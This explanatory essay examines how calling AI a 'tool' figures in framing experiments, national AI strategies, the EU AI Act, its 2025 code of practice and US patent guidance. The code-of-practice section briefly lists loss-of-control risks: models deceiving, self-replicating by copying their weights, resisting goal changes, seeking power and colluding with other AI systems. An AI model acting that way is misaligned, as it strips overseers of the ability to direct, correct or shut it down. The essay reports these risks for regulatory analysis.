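# Calling AI a tool: the phrase in policy and public debate since the 2010s, and whether it changes how people judge risk and regulation

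## What it means to call AI a tool, and how a description could change opinion

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do with their minds, such as writing text, recognising faces or planning a delivery route. Since the 2010s, governments, companies and commentators have often called these systems tools, in national strategies, laws, US Senate hearings and ordinary speech. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked more than 12,000 Americans for a metaphor for AI, and "tool" was among the twenty most common kinds of answer.

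People who call AI a tool are often making a point. Some mean that AI is nothing to fear, and others mean that engineers must keep it under human control. Experiments can test whether the word changes listeners' minds, and psychologists ran such experiments on other subjects, especially crime, well before they ran them on AI.

### Two descriptions of one system

Suppose a hospital installs a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the nurses work down the list. One journalist writes, "Nurses use the software to sort patients by urgency." Another writes, "The AI decides which patients the nurses see first." Both are fair accounts of the same program. The first uses tool framing, which describes AI as an instrument that people use and control, with no aims of its own. The second uses agent framing, which describes AI as something that acts, decides or pursues goals by itself.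 If a patient waits too long, readers of the first account will probably look to the staff for an explanation, while readers of the second will probably look to the machine.

Agent framing often comes with anthropomorphic language, which gives AI human traits ("thinks", "decides"), but either can appear without the other. "The system reorders the queue without a nurse's approval" describes a program acting independently but gives it no human trait. "Doctors have a tool that understands symptoms" calls the program a tool but gives it the human trait of understanding. An experimenter who swaps one whole sentence for another may therefore change both the framing and the human traits. The sentence about approval also makes a factual claim about the hospital. A reader who worries more after learning that no nurse checks the list is responding to that fact rather than to the wording.

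### "Is a tool" and "must remain a tool"

"AI is a tool" is a factual claim, while "AI must remain a tool" is a demand about how companies build AI and how governments supervise it. The two phrases look similar but can support opposing policies.

An opponent of new rules can argue from the descriptive use that, because AI is a tool and the law already holds people responsible for what they do with tools and manufacturers responsible for defects, AI needs no law of its own. This argument depends mostly on the claim about existing law. Cars, medicines and firearms are all instruments that people use, and governments have special rules for them, so a listener can agree that AI is a tool and still want a licensing scheme. The description more dependably sets aside one kind of worry, that the system might do something nobody asked it to do.

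Saying that AI must remain a tool implies that it could become something else. The demand also needs a means of enforcement, such as a duty to keep a person able to override the system or limits on what it may do unsupervised. This prescriptive use of the phrase tends to favor regulation but doesn't require it, since someone could share the ideal and trust customers to enforce it. Speakers often switch between describing AI as a tool and demanding that it remain one, sometimes within a sentence, and a survey respondent who sees only the word "tool" may read it either way. If half the respondents hear reassurance and half hear a warning, their reactions could cancel out, and an experiment could find no average effect even though the word changed nearly everyone's opinion.

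### "Tool" among the other metaphors

In *AI is Like…*, a literature review for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 comparisons for AI. Maas counts any wording that refers to some other thing as an analogy, so the review covers "tool" whether the word is taken literally or figuratively. He sorts the comparisons into five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and its side effects. "Tool" falls under how people relate to AI and "agent" under how AI works, so under this scheme a system could be both. The table lists some of the comparisons most relevant to this subject.

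| Description of AI | What it brings to a policymaker's attention, according to Maas |
|---|---|
| Tool | Reliability and engineering; no special relation to AI, because AI is not a subject |
| Product | Business as usual; procurement and product-safety rules |
| Autonomous system | Levels of autonomy, human control, gaps in accountability |
| Agent | Goals and incentives, surprising behaviour, power passing away from people |
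| Malicious actor's tool | Misuse by criminals or terrorists, attacks on a larger scale |
| Tool of power concentration | Surveillance, profiling, social control |

Two of the more alarming rows in the table contain the word "tool". Calling AI a tool does not specify who will use it, and it does not reduce the fear of misuse.

Maas argues that such choices matter in law because metaphors have effects throughout the life of a technology. They affect what engineers build and investors fund, which academic disciplines study the results, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, which remedies seem natural, and how legislators and judges apply the rules. In one of the historical cases Maas gives, Marxist-Leninist philosophers in the Soviet Union rejected the analogy between man and machine, and computers came to be described as "tools to think with" instead of "thinking machines". Researchers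 turned to managing large, complex systems, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. A state ideology backed the metaphor, so the case is poor evidence of the effect of wording alone.

The legal argument is stronger, because courts routinely reason by analogy, especially in common-law countries. A judge facing a new technology asks which familiar thing it most resembles, and that comparison determines which rules apply. Artists who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the programs "sophisticated collage tools", which would make each output a mash-up of stored copies. Defenders of the programs compared them to an art inspector who measures pictures and keeps none. Likewise, whether a US court compares a chatbot to a search engine or to an author could determine if its maker is liable for false statements. As an example of a poor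 fit, Maas notes that regulators who treat AI as a product turn to product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer injuries.

None of this requires that the public change its mind. A metaphor can steer a court through doctrine while leaving voters unmoved.

### From a word to a policy preference

The claim that calling AI a tool makes people less keen on regulation rests on a chain of steps, which its proponents seldom write out:

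wording → perceived autonomy → perceived threat → policy support

Calling AI a tool could lead readers to picture something that does only what its user directs. They would then think serious harm less likely or less severe (a change in risk perception) and so see less need for a rule, a ban or a new agency (a change in policy support). Describing AI as an agent should have the opposite effects.

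Calling AI a "tool" doesn't affect how autonomous it seems if readers already have a picture of AI, from films or daily use of a chatbot, that is too settled for one word to change. It also has no effect if the word is so common that readers don't notice it. People call a spreadsheet, a questionnaire and a tax a "tool" without picturing a hammer.

People can see a machine as autonomous without feeling threatened by it. Almost nobody fears lifts or thermostats, which run unattended, yet a chainsaw can be frightening without any autonomy. One reader may think an AI that acts by itself is more capable, and so expect more benefit from it. Another, told that AI is only a tool, may immediately worry about who will use it.

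The last link, from feeling threatened to supporting regulation, depends on politics. People who fear AI may still oppose regulation because they distrust the government more, or because they think rules are futile while rival countries press ahead. People who feel no threat may still favour rules to protect jobs or privacy. Wording might also change which policies people prefer without changing how much regulation they want overall. For example, calling AI a tool might increase support for penalties for misuse, while calling it an agent might increase support for limits on autonomy. A survey that asked only about "regulation" would miss that shift.

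### How researchers measure an effect of wording

The standard way to test whether a description changes opinion is a framing experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different description of the same subject, and ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers that is larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the descriptions.

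To compare experiments that used different questions, researchers convert each result into an effect size, usually written d. This is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.2, the groups overlap almost entirely. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average will have the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.2 at the usual threshold of significance, a researcher needs about 390 people per group, and for d = 0.1 about 1,570.

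One reason to expect the word "tool" to have little effect on policy support is that effects multiply along the four-step chain. Suppose, using invented but generous values, that the word lowers perceived autonomy by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of perceived autonomy moves perceived threat by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of threat moves policy support by 0.3. The word would then move policy support by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 7,500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting this effect, even if every link in the chain is real.

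That makes null results hard to read. When an ordinary significance test finds nothing, the effect may be absent or the sample too small. A Bayes factor helps to tell these apart by comparing two hypotheses directly:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A coin biased to land heads 60% of the time gives exactly 60 heads in 100 tosses about 8.1% of the time. A fair coin does so about 1.1% of the time, so that result is about 7.5 times as likely with the biased coin. Researchers can use the same kind of ratio to compare how well data fit an effect versus no effect. A ratio near 1 leaves the question open, and researchers commonly treat 3 as moderate evidence of an effect and 10 as strong evidence. A ratio of one-tenth is equally strong evidence of no effect. The ratio depends on how large an effect the researcher assumes, so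 a small but real effect may count as evidence of no effect if the researcher assumed a large one.

### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes the experiment that writers on metaphor and policy cite most readily. The researchers gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group, who leaned more towards remedies like schooling and poverty relief. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence, while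 most pointed to the statistics.

In a second version the two reports differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was nearly as wide, 71% to 54%. Both gaps equal a d of roughly 0.4 by a standard conversion. The effect vanished when readers only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor (64% and 65% for enforcement). In a version that asked which aspect of the problem people would investigate, the metaphor changed their choices when it opened the report but not when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows it. If so, "AI is a tool" should influence readers more at the start of a briefing than at the end.

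Their follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), replaced open answers with a list of policies and found the effect even among people who could not recall which metaphor they had read. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), the Dutch team of Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers tested this version of the study. They added a plain wording ("Crime is a problem") and, in two of four experiments, asked for people's preferences before the reading as well as after. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any experiment. Three had about 250 participants each and, by the team's own calculation, little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026. On a scale from 0 (two reform policies) to 2 (two enforcement policies), its participants averaged 1.05 after reading the beast version, 1.09 after the virus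 version and 1.10 after the plain one. Reading about crime did move people toward enforcement. In the Dutch-language experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before the report to 1.44 after it, whichever word the report contained.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the null result came from one item, neighbourhood watch programmes. Their raters had placed it slightly on the enforcement side in 2011, but new raters placed it on the reform side in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the item and pooled the relevant part of the Dutch team's largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0% of beast readers chose enforcement, against 29.6% of virus readers. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 876 people, and it was statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for party, age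 and sex. The result is also fragile, because the difference was reversed under the old classification. The better evidence is a further experiment in which 521 people chose between police patrols and school reform. In that experiment, 61.0% of beast readers and 53.4% of virus readers chose patrols, an effect size (d) of about 0.17.

That is less than half the original effect. The 2011 paper had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but in 2015 Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the effect at 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with a gap of 10 to 20 points between Republicans and everyone else. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found the effect after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they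 counted those answers as the original study had, the effect was no longer significant.

The exchange also raised the question of what to compare a metaphor with, which applies to AI as well. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" is not a neutral baseline, since their raters thought it made crime sound much less severe (58 on a 100-point scale) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78) did. "Software", "system" and "technology" also have their own associations. Steen and colleagues suggested that readers may need a metaphor only for a subject they cannot easily picture. Crime is familiar to most people. On that reasoning, a metaphor for AI would have had more influence when few people had used AI than it has now.

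A meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, covers 91 experiments on metaphor in political messages from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants. Metaphorical messages had an average advantage of d = 0.11 over literal ones. The average was 0.04 in experiments that changed only a few metaphorical words and 0.22 in those that built a whole message around a comparison, such as an election as a contest of strategy. The meta-analysis excludes the original beast and virus experiments because they had no literal version. The difference between beast and virus, like that between tool and agent framing, should be larger than these averages because two metaphors that push opinion in opposite directions end up further apart than either is from plain wording.

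The pooled figures also differ by what the experimenters measured. Changing a few words shifted beliefs about the facts by an average of 0.27 across 16 experiments, and attitudes, including policy preferences, by an average of 0.03 across 44. Risk perception is a belief and policy support is an attitude, so an experiment on the word "tool" could plausibly find an effect on risk perception but not on policy support. Even these averages may somewhat overstate the effect of metaphor, since experiments in journals reported larger effects (0.13) than those in dissertations, conference papers and books (0.05), although the difference was just short of significance.

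## National AI strategies since 2016

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out what it wants from AI and what it will fund or regulate to get it. Governments describe AI as a tool in these strategies, and they have good reason to if they plan to use it. They have also described AI as a force that will transform society whatever anyone decides, and sometimes as an actor that makes decisions itself.

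This mixture appears in the first of these documents, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the Obama administration published in October 2016. It was presented as preparation for "a future in which AI plays a growing role", wording that treats the spread of AI as settled and leaves the government to get ready for it. The report also places a demand on practitioners. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from a US privacy group, quotes its conclusion that they "must ensure that AI-enabled systems are governable" and able to work well with people. This is close to the prescriptive use of "tool", although the passage does not contain the word. In a follow-up report on jobs, the Executive Office of the President treated the government's role as reacting to AI, writing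 that aggressive "policy action will be needed" to help Americans who lose out to automation.

### A revolution already under way

Governments around the world published their own strategies over the next few years. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared 14 documents and speeches from China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them from 2017 to 2019. They read each one closely, grouped the recurring themes, and examined how the themes formed a story. The four governments told nearly the same story, in which AI is bringing a revolution that nobody can stop, countries that adopt it slowly will lose wealth and security, and national leaders must take charge because the outcome is still uncertain.

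China's State Council wrote in 2017 that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". In 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said the AI revolution "is happening today", not in 50 or 60 years. Germany's high-tech strategy of the same year warned that in the current phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". All three passages describe technological change as something that happens by itself, so that governments can choose only how quickly to respond.

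Bareis and Katzenbach see an inconsistency here, since leaders who call a change unstoppable leave themselves little to decide. I don't think the inconsistency is serious, because a government may be unable to stop a technology from spreading and still decide where to use it and who pays for the damage.

The four countries chose differently. The German government concentrated on manufacturing and ethical principles, and the French on fields such as medicine and low-emission transport. The Trump administration promised that a free market would benefit workers, while the Chinese government wanted AI to help it monitor society and keep order. Bareis and Katzenbach found the language of revolution in documents from all four countries, but they did not count phrases, so their study does not measure how much of each document this language takes up.

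*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) found similar language in 22 strategies that 21 European countries published between 2017 and 2020. AI appears in them as "an accelerating tide, a global race, or an unavoidable transformation". The study is mainly about emotion. One of the researchers sat on three committees that were drafting strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts and ran software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but most documents also had a smaller share of negative ones, often close to the hopeful passages. Belgium's drafters wrote that AI "can set us free" and then that "we are at risk of falling behind". Iceland's drafters put their warnings early, Germany's put theirs late, and Belgium's and Austria's spread theirs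 throughout.

Drafters also tried to calm their readers. One adviser complained to Bucher and colleagues of media "hysteria" about AI. The Finnish strategy notes that readers already ask their phones for advice, the Cypriot one compares AI with the steam engine and electricity, and the Icelandic one mentions the robots that factories have used since the 1960s. These comparisons work much like calling AI a tool, because they present it as one more machine that people have learned to live with. The researchers studied the strategies and the people who wrote them, not the public, so their work doesn't show whether the comparisons calmed anyone.

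### A tool and a revolution in one document

In May 2018 the Trump administration held a summit on AI for American industry. Its official summary, one of the documents Bareis and Katzenbach analysed, presents AI both as a tool and as part of a technological revolution. It describes AI as having "tremendous potential as a tool to empower the American worker". Three pages later, President Trump says the country is "on the verge of new technological revolutions".

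The summary's description of AI as a tool puts workers in charge of the technology, which is a natural reply to the fear that AI will take their jobs. It also supports a policy of limited government interference. If workers and companies create the benefits by using AI, the government can help by not interfering, and the summary's next sentence praises the "free-market approach to scientific discovery". At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, promised to remove barriers to innovation "wherever and whenever we can".

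The sentence about revolutions explains why AI deserves a White House summit, which a merely useful new tool would not. Trump said only that these revolutions "could" improve people's lives, so the passage treats change as less inevitable than Bareis and Katzenbach's reading suggests.

Macron's speech more clearly presents AI as an unstoppable transformation, but it also uses the idea of an instrument. Macron said the revolution was already happening, then warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology is "no longer an instrument of freedom" and becomes a means of control. He used "instrument" prescriptively, to describe what technology should be. He argued that France had to act at once because of the revolution, and that it should protect this ideal as it did so. He worried that democracies would give way to control through technology, not that a machine would have aims of its own.

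The two descriptions are compatible. Electricity, for example, is something people use, and few governments could have kept it out. Using both descriptions does not commit a speaker to any one policy. The Trump administration used them to argue for fewer barriers, and Macron used them to argue for moral responsibility.

### What governments want the instrument for

Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, examined the aims set for AI in 49 policy documents from the European Union and the United States, published from 2016 to 2018. One aim was economic growth. A 2016 White House report, for example, includes an estimate that AI could double annual growth by 2035 in the countries analysed. The other aim was to solve social problems, from chronic disease to climate change. Policy writers tended to treat AI as a simple fix for these problems,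 which also need political and economic remedies. They seldom asked whether the two aims might conflict.

Both aims make AI an instrument. The documents also tended to present regulation as a threat to competitiveness, with the European Commission's as the main exception. This doesn't show that describing AI as a tool weakens the case for rules, because the objection was that rules would hold back domestic companies, and that objection would apply equally to rules for an AI that acts by itself.

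Governments can also have a reason to intervene when the wrong people control an instrument. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues studied how the same 49 documents covered governance. They found that the documents' writers traced many of the problems with AI to the dominance of a few large companies, and wanted the state and the public to have more influence. The writers expected the state both to promote AI and to protect people from its risks. A British parliamentary group wrote in its report that government "must set the boundaries for what AI can and cannot do". The set also includes documents from think tanks, consultancies and civil society organisations, so it is a better guide to the policy debate than to official positions.

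Most of this research concerns rich countries. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations* (Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma, 2022) covers 12 strategies, including that of India, a lower-middle-income country. The Indian strategy's main goal is "AI for all", which presents AI as an instrument whose benefits should reach everyone. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma object that the strategy's writers neglected whether ordinary people would find the systems usable, and so treated people as objects of technological development instead of participants in it. On this reading, most Indians would receive the results of a tool that other people use.

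Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* is the widest comparison, covering strategies from 86 countries published between 2017 and 2026. Zhumadilov used large language models, with human checks, to extract how each strategy defines the problem, what it blames, what moral judgements it makes and what remedies it recommends. The preliminary results suggest that governments usually combine several frames and most often emphasise building national capacity. Concern about sovereignty and dependence on foreign countries is concentrated among lower-income and middle-power states. The results so far do not separate tool framing from agent framing, so they cannot show whether the strategies of 2026 call AI a tool less often than those of 2018 did.

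### AI as an actor

Some national strategies also describe AI as an agent. The Dutch government wanted people to know "when a decision is made by an AI", and who bears responsibility for it. Here the wording supports a demand for human accountability, because citizens who do not know that a machine made a decision can hardly find the person responsible for it.

China's 2017 plan goes further, stating that AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and "take the initiative in decision-making and reactions", and that it will be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability. The plan also calls AI a "new powerful engine" for the economy, thus describing it as an instrument of growth, a world-changing force and an actor. Because even a system that takes the initiative does so on the state's behalf, the officials who run it would still see it as a tool, though it would seem closer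 to an agent to the people it watches.

The most detailed case for reading strategies this way is Tuovinen's (2025) master's thesis, *Tekoälypolitiikka vallan kenttänä* ("AI policy as a field of power"), which analysed 44 Finnish government documents from 2017 to 2023. The economy ministry's 2017 definition refers to devices, software and systems that can learn and make decisions in almost the same way as people. Tuovinen remarks that nobody would choose such words for a robot vacuum cleaner. A 2020 transport ministry document describes AI more modestly, as following programmed logic and imitating what a person would do.

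Tuovinen concludes that Finnish policy portrays AI as an active subject, ranked below people but above other technologies, and portrays citizens as having to adapt. In passages about ethics, AI is a moral actor that has to fit Finnish values. In passages about efficiency, it takes over routine work and monitoring, and in those about international competition, it helps determine Finland's standing among other states.

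Tuovinen's method partly explains this result. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, Tuovinen assumed that the documents produce AI as a subject, and then asked what kind of subject it was. The thesis is therefore weak evidence on whether Finnish officials think of AI as an agent. Grammar alone is also weak evidence, since "AI raises productivity" no more implies that AI is an agent than "fertiliser raises yields" implies that fertiliser is one. The verbs in the 2017 definition are stronger evidence, because people don't use "learn" or "decide" to describe things like fertiliser.

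National strategies present AI as a tool, but not merely as one. Governments describe it as an instrument when they explain what they want from it, but they also call it a revolution to justify urgency and spending, and they write of machines making decisions when they discuss automation or who should be accountable for it.

### The 2025 US AI Action Plan

The second Trump administration kept the pairing of 2018 and made competition with other countries central. The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), opens with a statement from President Trump that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", and that competitors are racing "to exploit these technologies". GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan's promise of "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance",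 all at once. Yet in the plan's examples, people use AI as an instrument. It "will enable Americans to discover new materials", manufacture new drugs and find new ways to harness energy.

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) observes that the plan makes American dominance in AI a foundation of national security. This argument does not depend on whether AI is a tool or an agent. If AI is only a powerful tool, the argument implies that the United States should have the best one. Even if AI is dangerous in itself, a reader may conclude that a rival's AI would be worse and oppose any rule that might slow American companies.

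### Loss of control

The fears that Bucher and colleagues describe in European strategies include mass unemployment, biased recruitment software, privacy breaches and losing the global AI race, but not a machine that escapes its operators. Tuovinen found that Finnish policy assumes AI is "weak", or limited to narrow tasks. The White House report of October 2016 reflected a similar view. According to Conditt (2016), in *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report*, it put machines that learn and respond as people do decades away. The report mentioned the possibility of superintelligent machines beyond human control, but concluded that this should have little influence on current policy.

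Strategies that address control focus mostly on supervision. All 12 strategies in Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma's study treat explainable AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can understand, as important, although many reduce it to technical transparency. Norway's principles include robustness, safety and accountability. Measures like these help people notice and correct a faulty system, an ability that someone who wanted AI to remain a tool would also ask for.

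Britain's 2021 strategy was an exception, because it committed the government to taking seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that does not share human aims. The 2025 US plan justifies research into interpretability and control on the grounds that the armed forces cannot easily rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, the same complaint an engineer would make about an unreliable tool.

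## The EU AI Act and other laws that treat AI as a tool

A national strategy can call AI an instrument on one page and a decision-maker on another with few consequences, but a law has to specify who must obey it and who is liable when something goes wrong. In European and American law, calling AI a tool has mainly been a way to assign those duties and that liability to the people and companies that build or use it.

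### The European Parliament and "electronic persons"

In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament wrote that the more autonomous robots are, the less they count as "simple tools in the hands of other actors", such as the manufacturer, the owner or the user. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on robots and the harm they cause. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

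Members were concerned that some victims might go uncompensated. Under the rules of the time, a victim could claim from someone whose conduct led to the robot's harmful act, if that person could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that keeps learning after its sale might do something nobody could have foreseen, leaving the victim with no such person to claim from. Members thought product liability law was too narrow to fill this gap because, as they read it, it covered only manufacturing defects and required victims to prove both the defect and its link to the damage.

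The resolution asked the Commission to study six remedies. Five dealt with insurance and compensation funds, and the sixth was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A company is a legal person without being human, so it can own money, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A robot with similar standing could presumably have paid its victims from a fund attached to it.

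Critics often described this as a plan to grant robots personhood. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer who wrote an open letter against the idea, appealed for signatures by calling the text a resolution "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots" (Nevejans, 2018, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*). Members had only asked the Commission to consider legal personality. In the same resolution they wrote that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", and that people must keep control over intelligent machines at all times. This is the kind of control people have over tools, though members described robots as less and less like tools.

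By April 2018, more than 150 experts had signed the letter, which called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). Their objection was partly factual. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they teach themselves. They thought the machines of 2018 were closer to tools than Parliament supposed.

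Gizmodo reported another objection to personhood, that manufacturers would escape liability. Manufacturers would still pay if they had to keep the robot's fund full, but without that requirement, they could keep their money while victims went uncompensated once the fund ran out. The same objection applies to another of the six remedies, which would have let manufacturers, owners and users limit their liability by paying into a fund.

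According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018) at Utrecht University, the signatories also feared that giving robots legal status modelled on that of a natural person could give them rights, in conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. This objection is weaker against the resolution's actual wording, which mentions a duty to pay for damage but no rights. The signatories also rejected the company as a model, arguing that a company has people who direct it.

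The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and Parliament withdrew its support for the idea in an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI. Members held that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

### From "is a tool" to "should serve as a tool"

The wording that reached the AI Act came from the European Commission. Its policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which supported a set of voluntary ethics guidelines, says that AI is "a tool that has to serve people" and not an end in itself. The sentence uses "tool" both descriptively, to say what AI is, and prescriptively, to say that it must serve people.

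A few paragraphs later, the officials wrote that AI creates new problems because it lets machines "take and implement decisions without human intervention". They still called AI a tool, but argued that it therefore needs supervision. Their rule of thumb was that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Here the idea of AI as a tool leads to more regulation, because the further a system is from being a tool under human control, the more its makers have to do. The officials also hoped that a reputation for trustworthy AI would give European companies a commercial advantage.

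The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Recital 6, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, calls for AI to be a human-centric technology and continues, "It should serve as a tool for people". The wording is plainly borrowed from the Commission's 2019 paper, as both sentences end with the same phrase about "the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". But the recital replaces the paper's "is" with "should", so it sets out what AI ought to be, and anyone who cites it as proof that EU law considers AI a mere tool is misreading it.

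Recitals give the legislators' reasons for an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they impose no duties of their own. A developer therefore doesn't break the AI Act just by building a system that fails to serve as a tool for people. The closest binding rule is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

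### Autonomous systems, human duties

The Act's legal definition of AI sounds much less like a description of a tool. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system runs on machines, works with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. For "explicit or implicit objectives", it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments".

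Recital 12, which explains the definition, adds that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" that its provider had in mind (quoted from the online copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation). This fits tool framing poorly, because it allows for a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers wanted. The definition's phrase "varying levels" of autonomy covers both a spam filter and a system that runs unattended for days, so it does not commit the EU to the view that all AI is highly autonomous.

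Recital 6 and the definition are compatible because they serve different purposes. The definition determines which machines the law covers, and autonomy is one reason to cover a machine. The duties fall on people and organisations, never on the AI system. A "provider" is a person, company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is one that uses a system "under its authority". A more autonomous system may mean more work for its provider, but none of the provider's responsibility passes to the system.

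The Act also defines a "serious incident" by its outcome, whether or not anybody intended it. The term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to a death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

In *Human like or a tool*, Reed (2025) set out to compare "human-like" and "tool" metaphors in the AI Act and the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The abstract describes a plan but gives no findings, so it remains unclear how the two kinds of language are balanced in either law.

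### Loss of control in the 2025 code of practice

The language of agents is strongest in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Act places extra duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic" risks, and the code sets out how they can meet those duties. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they write that they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

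Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary. Three are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These mostly fit the idea of AI as a tool, since the main worry is what somebody might do with the model. The fourth is loss of control, which Samwald and colleagues define as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They list deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking as possible causes.

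The code describes abilities and tendencies that a simple tool such as a hammer does not have. Its glossary allows for a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, out of secure storage. Its list of tendencies to look for includes "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have. The code itself puts "colluding" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, perhaps to avoid claiming that models have human motives. It does not do so for "lawlessness", although that term's definition compares a model with a person.

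These duties fall on the company, not the model. Before putting the model on the market, the company must work out how a loss of control could happen, test for it, reduce the risk and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Recital 6, AI should serve as a tool for people, and a model that nobody can direct or shut down would no longer do so. The code helps put this ideal into practice by treating the model as something that might act against its makers' wishes. If the drafters had assumed that AI already is a tool, rather than that it should be one, they would have had little reason to include the risk.

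### Patents for inventions made with AI

The US patent office uses the word "tool" as a plain description. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025, describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment, software and research databases.

The notice replaced guidance from February 2024, which had examiners judge an inventor who used AI by a test that courts had devised for joint inventors. That test requires, among other things, that each person made a significant contribution to the invention. The office now considers it a mistake to apply the test when only one person is involved, because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. Examiners instead decide whether the human conceived the invention, which takes more than a goal or a research plan. The person must have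 had a definite and complete idea of the invention, so that only ordinary skill was needed to carry it out.

According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025), the USPTO presents the change as carrying out a Trump executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The change does remove a special test, but calling AI a tool does not guarantee an easier route to a patent. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a drug to treat a disease, and the system produces a complete molecule the chemist had never imagined. Under the guidance, the system may "generate ideas" and still be a tool, so it can't be the inventor. But if the chemist had only a goal, no human conceived the molecule, and the chemist may not be an inventor either.

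Officials supported comparing AI to a tool by citing an old rule that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others" without sharing the credit. Courts developed that rule for help from people and books. Because the rule covers ideas, which equipment such as a microscope doesn't offer, the officials' comparison presents AI partly as equipment and partly as an assistant whose contribution does not count.

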